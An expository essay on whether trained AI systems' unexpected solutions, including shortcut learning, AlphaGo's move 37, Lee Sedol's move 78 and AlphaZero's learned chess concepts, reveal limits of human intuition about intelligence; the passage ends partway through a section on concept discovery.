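# Unforeseen routes to understanding in trained AI models, and the limits of human intuition about intelligence

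## The argument from surprising machines, and the terms it uses

A trained AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training automatically adjusts these numbers until the program scores well on some goal. People choose the goal, but nobody writes down the steps the finished program uses to get from a question to an answer, and sometimes its builders never thought of those steps. The best-known example is AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game of Go, and there are others from chess, arithmetic and, in 2026, mathematical proof. Some people conclude from these examples that humans are poor judges of what intelligence requires. Others consider the same systems, including the odd ways they fail, and see statistical pattern matching that happens to work on many problems. The dispute is older than the technology, and much of it arises because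 the two sides use the same words differently.

### What designers fix and what training finds

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, programs built from many layers of simple arithmetic. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break such a system down into four parts. The architecture lays down which operations follow which, and leaves the weights blank. The data are examples, for instance pictures together with their correct labels. The task is a formula that boils the network's performance on those examples down to one number, the error. Last comes a learning rule, which in its plainest form is

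θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error climbs most steeply, and η for the length of the step. Training begins with random weights and takes this small step downhill over and over. The designers choose everything in the formula except the values of θ that come out at the end.

An engineer can record every weight at every step of this process, but the resulting systems are still hard to explain. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the parts interacting in ways too complex for anyone to foresee the result, and to the lack, so far, of a unified theory of why the networks perform as well as they do. A model's route is the procedure that its final weights carry out to get from input to answer. An unforeseen route is one that the designers neither built in nor predicted.

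A goal does not determine how it is reached. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two students, Alice, who has spent weeks immersed in Hannibal's exploits, and Bob, who has learned the book by rote. The exam asks whether Hannibal had 19, 34 or 40 elephants, and Bob does very well. A teacher who sees only the grades would think he is the better student. Like the error L in the formula above, the grade depends only on whether the answers are right, so it gives no information about how the student arrived at them.

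Geirhos and colleagues also built a small network that behaves like Bob. They trained it to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: sorting by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network used position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes around. This is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers in training but relies on a cue that stops working in other conditions. The architecture mattered too, since a convolutional network, another common type, could not have taken this shortcut.

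The designers' choices therefore narrow the range of possible routes without determining which one a model takes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines how wide the remaining range can be. The paper calls a training set-up underspecified if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind kept back from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models with matching scores performed differently on tests that departed from the training conditions. Someone who repeats the same training procedure may therefore get a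 model that takes a different route, without noticing.

A simple training goal can also produce something more complex than the goal suggests. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, train mainly by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this reveals little about how the models make their predictions. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) compares training with evolution. Natural selection favors only fitness, yet it produced eyes and wings because seeing and flying improved fitness. Similarly, the best way to predict text may involve a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever the text describes. This argument supports only the possibility of a world model, and finding out whether a given model has one requires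 examining its internal workings.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a network's internals to work out which procedure it carries out. Their basic concept is the representation, a pattern of numbers inside the model that stands for some feature of the input. Researchers often use the word for any internal pattern, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reserve it for patterns whose function is to carry information about something outside the model and so to drive its behaviour. Researchers usually detect a feature with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read it from the model's representations. The simplest probe takes the list of internal numbers x, computes w · x + b, with w and b learned from labelled examples, and classifies the feature as present when the result is positive.

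A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the pattern and observe how the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz recount an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers had found a pattern that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When they set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The reply shows at least that the pattern affected the output.

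### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument from surprising machines can stand in four lines.

1. People hold that nothing can do a certain task well without a certain human faculty.
2. A trained system does the task well by a route in which that faculty plays no part.
3. So the task does not require the faculty, and the intuition about the requirement was wrong.
4. So similar intuitions about what intelligence in general requires deserve less trust.

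The step to line 3 is deductive. A single counterexample refutes the claim that nothing can do the task without the faculty, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. The step to line 4 is inductive. It generalises from some failed intuitions to others of the same family, and its strength depends on how many cases there are and how they were collected. The sample may be biased, because people talk about machines that do something unexpected but rarely about correct predictions of what would be hard for machines. A proper estimate of how often such intuitions fail would need the whole record of past predictions about AI.

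The premises also need checking. Line 1 is a historical claim, and people more often assume such requirements than state them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a "same strategy assumption", the tacit belief that anything that performs like a human must work like one, and illustrate it with rats. Some laboratory rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint. The experimenters had wrongly assumed that only colour vision would solve the maze. This showed them that their maze did not test colour vision, but taught them nothing new about what colour vision requires. This kind of surprise satisfies the argument up to line 3 only if "the task" means the maze itself, and then line 3 is true but not very interesting.

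Line 2 claims both that the system does the real task and that it does so without the faculty. Suppose the faculty is understanding, and an enthusiast says that a surprising system does understand, in its own way. This contradicts the second claim. The task may well require understanding, as the intuition in line 1 holds, and the case refutes only the separate belief that no machine could understand. The same case cannot show both that a task needs no understanding and that the machine that did it understood, unless "understanding" changes meaning during the argument, as it often does.

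### Lovelace and Turing on surprise

Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement against machine originality in the 1840s, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She still thought it could produce new results, remarking elsewhere in the notes that it could solve formulas nobody had ever worked out, provided people knew the series of operations to go through.

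The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) took up her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He answered the complaint that a machine never does anything really new by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. He thought the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise was a better objection, because experience can settle it, and machines surprised him "with great frequency". He explained that he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry, assuming for example that two voltages would be equal, and had forgotten the assumption by the time the experiment was over.

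Turing expected his critic to reply that such surprises come from a creative mental act by the observer and reflect no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative mental act whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine. The objection would therefore also count against a human author. He added that it leads back to the question of consciousness and away from surprise. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that a mind that has a fact sees all its consequences at once.

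This seems right as a defence, but it establishes less than people sometimes think. A surprise is evidence about the expectation that failed, so it bears directly on human intuition. By itself, it is no evidence that whatever caused it understands anything, since dice and weather surprise us too.

Turing makes his stronger point later in the same paper, where he discusses machines that learn. He says the teacher of such a machine will often be very largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. He describes learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and recommends searching partly at random, as evolution does, because there is probably a very large number of satisfactory solutions. Seventy years later, D'Amour and colleagues measured something close to this abundance of solutions. Learning also removes the condition on which Lovelace relied, because the teacher knows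 how to order the training but does not know the operations it produces. Turing therefore found it strange to claim that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, and he noted that Lovelace's own sentence does not contain the word "only".

### Three things people mean by understanding

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing. When asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", 51% said yes and 49% said no. Part of that split is presumably over what "understand" means.

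In the least demanding sense of the word, understanding something means succeeding on new cases. A pupil who can do sums that were not in the book understands addition. This sense is attractive because an outside observer can check it, though the check is less simple than it looks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the distinction in cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's mistaken beliefs because she did not follow the wording of the question, and a language model may fail one because of the required reply format. A single result, whether a success or a failure, does not establish whether the capacity is there.

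In a second use of the term, a system understands if it reaches its answers by a compact internal procedure that mirrors the structure of the problem. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common among philosophers of knowledge, that to understand is to grasp how things connect. They speak of "principled understanding" when a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit, a small working part of the network, that connects those facts. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the contrast with addition. A giant table of memorised sums is not competence at addition, because it fails on any sum that is not in the table, while a network with a general method of adding could count as competent even if no human adds that way. Whether such a procedure counts as understanding depends on the philosophers' criteria.

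The third use requires knowledge that its owner can explain and teach. Mitchell and Krakauer write that human concepts let people explain their understanding to others, as well as make predictions, draw analogies and reason about what would have happened otherwise. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) also includes explanations in its definition, along with questions and answers.

A system can easily have understanding in one of these uses of the word and not in another. A network that only outputs sums may contain an elegant method of addition but be unable to describe it. A lookup table that covers every question an examiner happens to ask will pass for understanding in the first use and fail in the second. And people may learn a good deal by studying what a system does even if it cannot explain itself, but then they are the ones doing the explaining and teaching.

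### The opposing reading: brittle pattern use

Skeptics can accept the surprising results and still deny that they show understanding. They hold that a trained model picks up far more statistical regularities in its data than a person could notice, and that it does well where those regularities hold and fails where they don't, often in ways no competent human would. Mitchell and Krakauer report the skeptics' view that our surprise reflects a lack of intuition about what correlations can produce at such a scale. Both sides therefore conclude that human intuition was wrong, either about what the task requires or, as skeptics hold, about how much correlation alone can achieve.

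The evidence for the second reading can be very clear. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. Each item gave a short argument and two statements, and the model had to pick the statement consistent with the argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose citizenship for life, and the two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's performance dropped to roughly random guessing.

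Cases like this led Geirhos and colleagues to adapt a rule from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results equally well. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and questions whether human exams should be used to test models at all. Examiners ask a few questions and infer from the answers whether someone understands the concept. This is safe with people because they misunderstand things in familiar ways. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept.

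This reading has limits. An unfamiliar method is not in itself a defect, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any departure from the human strategy as proof that the model's solution lacks generality. Calling a cue a "shortcut" also implies that it fails under some conditions. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations spurious if a large enough system of them did everything that human understanding does. Beckmann and Queloz find memorised fragments, shallow rules of thumb and compact general procedures in the same networks, so a verdict has to be about a particular model on a particular task.

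Four questions help to reach one.

1. Does the system succeed on new cases, and are they new in a way that matters? Held-out examples of the same kind would not have exposed the network that sorted stars from moons by position.
2. What is the route? Success alone cannot tell, since many procedures fit one task, and a probe needs an intervention to back it up.
3. Where does it break? Williams and colleagues point out that edge cases and patterns of breakdown are evidence about the procedure itself, because different procedures fail in different places. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) suggests one such check, which is to change the surface of a question in a way that people would ignore and see whether the model's answer changes too.
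4. Can people learn from it? If experts can extract an idea from the system, and then use it themselves on problems where the system gives no help, the idea was more than a quirk of one set of weights.

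## AlphaGo's 37th move, and the move that beat AlphaGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent surrounds and captures them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are short, but for decades Go was the standard example of a game that computers could not play well. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game has become shorthand for an idea that no human would have had. Whether it deserves that reputation depends on how AlphaGo arrived at the move, how good the move was and how much it changed.

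### From human games to self-play

A computer could in principle play Go perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) puts the number of continuations at roughly bᵈ, where b is the number of legal moves in a turn and d is the length of a game. In chess b is about 35 and d about 80, while in Go b is about 250 and d about 150, which makes about 10³⁶⁰ continuations. A program therefore has to consider only a few moves in each position and judge positions long before the game is over. AlphaGo uses a separate neural network for each task.

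The policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. Each training step adjusts the weights σ in the direction

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p_σ(a|s) / ∂σ

where s is the position and a the move that the human player chose there. The step makes that move a little more probable the next time. On positions kept back from training, the network's favourite move was the human's move 57.0% of the time. DeepMind also trained a much cruder network that was right only 24.2% of the time but needed two millionths of a second for a move instead of three thousandths.

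Next came self-play. A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and the training goal changed from predicting moves to winning:

Δρ ∝ (∂ log p_ρ(aₜ|sₜ) / ∂ρ) · zₜ

Here ρ stands for the weights of the copy, and zₜ is +1 if the player who moved at turn t went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training makes every move of a won game more probable, including the bad ones, and every move of a lost game less probable. Over many games, good moves gain probability overall because they appear more often on the winning side. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only by imitation. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulated games for each move.

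The value network takes a position and returns one number, a prediction of who will win if the self-play network plays both sides. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

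### How the search chooses a move

During a game AlphaGo combines these networks in a tree search, which builds up a tree of moves and replies by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree. At every step it takes the move a with the highest sum

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. N(s,a) counts those simulations, and the sum under the root counts the simulations through all the moves b available in the position. P(s,a) is the prior probability that the policy network assigns to the move before the search has tried it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The term u is an exploration bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search keeps visiting them.

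When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network predicts the result, v, and the crude fast network plays the game out to the end, with result z. AlphaGo combines the two into V = (1 − λ)v + λz and includes V in the average for each move that led to the position. An even mix, λ = 0.5, worked best in tests. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move that the simulations visited most often.

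The priors used in choosing move 37 came from the policy network trained on human games, although the self-play version was the stronger player. The human-trained network worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. Self-play influenced the search mainly through the value network.

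The following invented numbers illustrate what the formula does to an unpopular move. Suppose there are three legal moves, c is 5, values run from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), and an untried move starts with a value of 0. After 10,000 simulations, the search might look like this.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual move | 0.6 | 9,000 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.133 |
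| Second choice | 0.3999 | 1,000 | −0.07 | 0.200 | 0.130 |
| Odd move | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The next simulation goes to the usual move. But the odd move's bonus keeps growing with the total number of simulations while the move itself remains untried. After about 52,000 simulations, its score overtakes those of the other two moves, so a search that stops earlier never examines it.

What the search does next depends on how it evaluates the position after the odd move. If that first evaluation is +0.3, the move's score rises to about 0.36, and the search keeps returning to it as long as its average holds up. The move still needs around 49,000 more simulations to become the most visited. If the first evaluation is −0.1, perhaps because the move's benefit only appears much later, the search doesn't try it again until about 660,000 simulations have gone by. A low prior therefore delays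 a move but doesn't rule it out, and the search can miss a good move because time runs out or the first evaluation was misleading. With a prior of 25%, the search would have tried the same move within the first few simulations.

### Game two, 10 March 2016

Lee had just placed a stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo, playing black, made its 37th move at P10, diagonally next to that stone and one line closer to the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It is meant to press the opponent's stone down towards the edge while building strength in the middle. Players normally make it against a stone on the third line. They usually thought that playing it against a stone on the fourth line let the opponent secure too much territory along the side.

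Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank (9 dan) commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then took it off, apparently assuming somebody had relayed the move wrongly. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, one commentator said "I think we're seeing an original move" while he checked his screens for a mistake. Lee thought for nearly fifteen minutes before answering at P11. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, reviewed the game and called the move "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and Lee's reply "exquisite". Control of the game changed hands several times afterwards, in An's view. Both players used their full two hours, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), and Lee resigned after 211 moves. He later said he had never felt ahead.

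The experts also misread move 167 that day. It came late in the game and seemed to give Lee a chance, and commentators took it for a blunder. DeepMind explained that the program maximises its probability of winning and ignores the margin, so it chooses a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty points. This habit was predictable from the training formula, in which z is +1 for a win of any size. The move surprised commentators because they assumed AlphaGo was trying to win by a larger margin, as many human players do.

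### What the one in ten thousand measures

Just after the match, Google, which owns DeepMind, said that "based on our data", move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. In Google Arts & Culture's account, Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 five months earlier, attributes the figure to "AlphaGo's calculations". Neither statement names a network. The most likely source is the policy network trained on KGS games, because it estimates how likely a human is to play each move. If so, the figure describes the habits of strong online players as that network had learned them. It doesn't measure the quality of the move, and nobody counted ten thousand similar games to obtain it.

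The estimate may also be rough. The 57% accuracy measures how often the network's top choice was right, which is little help in judging whether a probability of 0.01% should have been 0.1%. Humans also play moves this improbable more often than one might expect. If 200 of the 250 legal moves in a typical position have a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a human will play one of those 200 about once in fifty turns, usually as a blunder. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, likewise says in Google Arts & Culture's account that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random, and that a move counts as creative only if it also works.

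In the published design, the search would have used this number, because the human-trained network supplies the priors. A temperature setting first makes the network's probabilities more or less extreme, so the stored prior need not have been exactly 0.0001. That design belonged to the version that beat Fan Hui. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the later version, which played Lee, used "a similar approach". So P10 probably began with a very low prior, which its evaluations then overcame, as in the lucky branch of the example above. But none of these accounts gives the prior that the program stored for P10, the number of visits, or the values of the rival moves.

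A low prior only makes a move harder for the search to reach, and a move gets no bonus for being unlike human play. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the daring in the story people often tell, in which AlphaGo knew that no human would play there and did it anyway.

The number does support the narrower claim that a program which only imitated its human examples would almost never have played P10. AlphaGo's preference for the move came from its value network, playouts and search, and nobody had built a judgment about fifth-line shoulder hits into any of them.

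### The same position in a stronger program

Go programs have improved a great deal since 2016, and anyone can download one and analyze the position with it. The main developer of KataGo, a leading open-source program, reports that a recent KataGo network gives P10 a probability of about 25% before any search. This is compatible with AlphaGo's figure of 0.01% because the two numbers measure different things. AlphaGo's human-trained network estimated what a person would play. KataGo's network has learned from an enormous amount of self-play and estimates which moves are worth playing, so one of its first proposals can be a move that people almost never play.

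The developer also reports that KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves, including Lee's reply, and that both players had other options that were about equally good.

The flat evaluation is weaker evidence than it may seem. An accurate evaluation already assumes that the player will find the best move, so playing that move can't raise it, even if the move rescues the game. Whether a move was decisive depends on how much worse the alternatives were. The developer also observed that AlphaGo's alternatives to move 37 were not much worse, so the move was not decisive.

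DeepMind's account is different. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis (2026) said the move "proved to be decisive" because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. He called this a display of incredible foresight. The stone may well have been useful later, but that does not show that it decided the game. If AlphaGo had played another move, the next hundred moves would have gone differently, and other stones would have ended up in the right place. Supporting Hassabis's claim would require comparing this game with those that would have followed other moves. KataGo allows a rough version of that comparison, and the result counts against the claim.

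The KataGo evidence consists of one developer's informal remarks about one position, without a table of evaluations. KataGo is also a trained program built on AlphaGo's ideas, so it could share some of AlphaGo's errors, and later attacks on superhuman Go programs have shown that such errors exist. Still, this evidence is a better guide to the strength of the move than the astonishment of people who had never seen it before.

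### Calculation or judgement

KataGo's developer thinks the difficulty of move 37 lay mostly in judging positions, not in reading further ahead than any person can, as one might assume. There was no sharp fight around P10 and no long forced sequence to work out. A professional could easily see the likely replies and the shapes they would leave on the board. The question was whether those shapes would be worth having over the next fifty or a hundred moves, and there are too many possibilities to settle that by calculation. Professionals in 2016 saw the same shapes but valued them differently than AlphaGo did.

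This fits what Silver and colleagues had found. A version of AlphaGo that evaluated positions with its value network and no playouts was already stronger than every other Go program. In the match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov.

The developer's account needs adjusting for AlphaGo. KataGo's network proposes P10 straight away, but AlphaGo, if it used human priors, needed its search to reach the move. So the search probably mattered more in 2016 than it would now. But its role was to give the value network an unpopular move to evaluate, and a program that evaluated positions poorly would have searched just as long and discarded the move.

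The strengths and weaknesses of today's Go programs are nearly the reverse of what people used to expect of computers. According to the developer, the programs play best in quiet positions that offer many reasonable moves with subtle trade-offs. They are weakest in long, sharp sequences where one mistake ruins everything, and a human professional can still occasionally read further ahead than the program in those sequences.

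Fan Hui recalls in Google Arts & Culture's account that he arrived at DeepMind full of confidence in 2015, because Go "requires creativity and intuition" and people don't usually associate those with a computer program. The evidence suggests that training gave AlphaGo something that functions like intuition, a fast and mostly reliable sense of which positions are good. If so, he was right about what Go requires but wrong about what computers lack. Move 37 is therefore a poor example of a machine succeeding at a task that turned out not to need intuition.

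Move 37 did refute a much smaller intuition, the rule of thumb against fifth-line shoulder hits in positions like this one. The correction was mild, since the move turned out to be about as good as the alternatives. The developer puts it on a continuum with surprising moves by human experts. Top professionals also use a feeling about the whole board to choose moves that a strong amateur would never consider.

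### Lee's move 78

Three days later, in game four, Lee was losing again. Commentators had begun to consider his position lost when he played move 78 at L11, wedging a white stone between two black ones in the centre of the board. Gu Li, a 9-dan professional who was commentating, said he had not seen it coming and called it a divine move. The London Review of Books (2016) reported another nickname, the "Touch of God", and described the move as a moment of apparently inexplicable intuition.

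Google gave Lee Sedol's move 78 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, the same odds it gave AlphaGo's move 37 earlier that week. The famous figure therefore doesn't distinguish machine ideas from human ones.

AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate stayed high until about move 87 and then collapsed. From there until move 101, the program played a series of very poor moves. David Ormerod, who reviewed the games, considered such moves typical of programs that rely on simulated playouts. AlphaGo was set to resign when its estimate fell below 20%, and it did so after move 180.

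Ormerod suspected that the search had neglected the crucial line because it looked unpromising. The selection formula shows how that could happen, but the low prior on move 78 can only be part of the explanation. While AlphaGo was choosing its earlier moves, a prior of 0.0001 on L11, where move 78 was played, would have kept most simulations away from that point, so the program could reach the position without having examined the danger. Once the stone was on the board, its prior no longer mattered, because AlphaGo began a search from the new position and had to find the right reply. Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, said in June 2016 that the policy network had failed to guide the search to the correct continuation, so the program had the same trouble with its own best reply as it had with move 78.

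Huang also reported that DeepMind had since corrected the weakness, and that the improved AlphaGo kept Black's advantage after move 78. By that assessment, the divine move would not have won against correct play. It was still a reasonable choice, because White was already behind, and a player who is losing does well to set the problem that the opponent is most likely to get wrong. Lee's move won the game by exposing a weakness in the version of AlphaGo he played.

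The two moves' reputations therefore fit them rather badly. Move 37 was sound, but the game did not depend on it. Move 78 changed the result of a game, although a better program would have countered it. Players and journalists treated both as flashes of genius at the time, mainly because nobody expected either, but surprise is a poor guide to whether a move is strong or whether it matters.

### What professionals took from the programs

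If people learned something true about Go from move 37, their play should have changed. Fan Hui, the first to report an effect, said his games against AlphaGo had taught him to see things he had missed before. Between his defeat and March 2016, his world ranking rose from 633rd to about 300th. But this is one player over a few months, and practice against any very strong opponent might have helped him as much.

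Over the next year the effect spread to the openings. Around New Year 2017 an improved version of AlphaGo won 60 online games out of 60, mostly against leading professionals. KataGo's developer thinks that many of those games were already going very badly for the human by the end of the opening, and that this would happen less today. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that a successor trained without human games rediscovered many standard corner sequences and then came to prefer previously unknown variations. In December 2017 DeepMind released a teaching tool with the winning chances of 6,000 openings, and some corner sequences that generations of players had learned went out of use.

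*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman Go program compared each move with the one it would have chosen. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more moves that had no precedent in the earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

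This is evidence that people learned something, but it doesn't show what they learned. A Go program graded the moves, so a professional who had memorised a program's usual openings would score better for that reason alone. The growing share of unprecedented moves is more encouraging, because players who leave the known sequences have to decide for themselves, although they may have prepared some of those moves with a program. The study also compares periods, so it cannot separate the influence of AlphaGo, let alone of a single move, from everything else that changed in professional Go.

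KataGo's developer doubts that the new openings matter much for human results, because the mistakes people make later outweigh an advantage that would decide a game between two programs. The developer thinks players benefit more from being able to have a program check any game within minutes and find where it went wrong, as chess players had long done. One amateur says that players at their level have stopped using certain corner sequences because the programs rate them as inferior, though hardly any of those players are strong enough to understand why.

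## Chess ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The record in Go does not show whether professionals learned ideas from the programs or memorised sequences. Researchers could look more closely in chess, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game without using any human games. They could study which human ideas it had found by itself, and whether it had others that people could learn.

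### From the rules to mastery

AlphaGo began with human games. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, began with random weights and the rules. Its single network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. At first both are noise. AlphaZero then plays against itself and runs a tree search before every move. The search produces its own move probabilities, π, based on how often its simulations visited each move, and the finished game supplies a result, z. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

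l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicted the result well, and the second is small when its move probabilities, p, are close to those of the search, π. The third discourages large weights. Because the search looks ahead from the network's guesses, π tends to be a little better than p. The network learns to immediately propose moves that the search needed many simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better proposals.

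AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games. Stockfish scored a position by adding up human-designed features, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king, and it examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. In a match of 100 games at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

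AlphaZero is a useful test of whether a network can develop human chess ideas without human examples. Any human ideas in AlphaGo might have come from the human examples it was given. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, a way of encoding the board, an architecture and a search method, none of which includes the idea that a queen is worth about nine pawns or that an exposed king is a liability. If the network has such ideas, it must have acquired them by playing chess. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero found and frequently played each of the twelve most popular human openings during self-play. This was an early hint that it had acquired human ideas, but it could have chosen the same moves as human players for different reasons.

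### Human concepts without human games

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for those reasons inside the network. They represented each human concept as a function that assigns a number to a position, for example 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the functions came from Stockfish's evaluation, and they wrote 116 more. They fed positions from 100,000 human games into AlphaZero's network and trained separate probes for every layer and many stages of training to read each concept from the network's internal numbers.

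A probe can succeed even if the network did not learn the concept in training, because the concept may be easy to compute from the board or a large network may make it readable even with random weights. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input and on the untrained network, and for many concepts the accuracy was low in both. Accuracy typically stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million in training. After that, it rose quickly through the early layers of the network and levelled off by about the tenth of twenty.

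The researchers tested how these concepts related to the network's judgement by predicting v from the concepts alone, using the formula tanh(w · c + b), where c lists the concept values and w their weights. Material (the total value of the pieces) and space had measurable weight after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained measurable weight after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000. When the formula used only piece counts, the weights approached the values in chess textbooks after 128,000 steps.

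Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the paper's authors, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. In his judgement, the version from step 16,000 had only a crude sense of the value of the pieces, which human beginners also learn first. It lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement was in king safety.

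AlphaZero's development only partly resembled the history of human chess. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits, where 0 means that one move is certain and 4.32 means that all twenty are equally likely. In recorded human games, variety rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century, as players found alternatives to the king's pawn opening. In AlphaZero's play, it fell from 4.32 to 2.86 during training. Different training runs also ended with different preferences. In one position of the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and two other runs gave the other reply a probability nearly as high.

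McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only correlations, so it can't establish that AlphaZero uses the concepts. Late in training, as AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from the network, and so did its measure of material in the later layers. A separate attempt to break the later layers down into simpler patterns left most of those patterns unexplained. Human concepts account for a good deal of what happens in the first half of the network. The second half may only be choosing a move, or it may be computing something chess players have no name for.

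### Searching for what people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for knowledge that humans lack. They call such knowledge M − H, meaning machine knowledge minus human knowledge. Their leading example is AlphaGo's move 37, which they call exceptionally strong, though KataGo's evaluation doesn't support that description. They exclude superhuman ability that comes only from computing power, since people can't learn anything from a program that finds a move only by checking millions of positions.

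The method starts from positions in AlphaZero's own games where two late versions of the program choose different moves. The versions differ by 75 rating points, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker. Their disagreement suggests that playing the position well requires something the network learned late.

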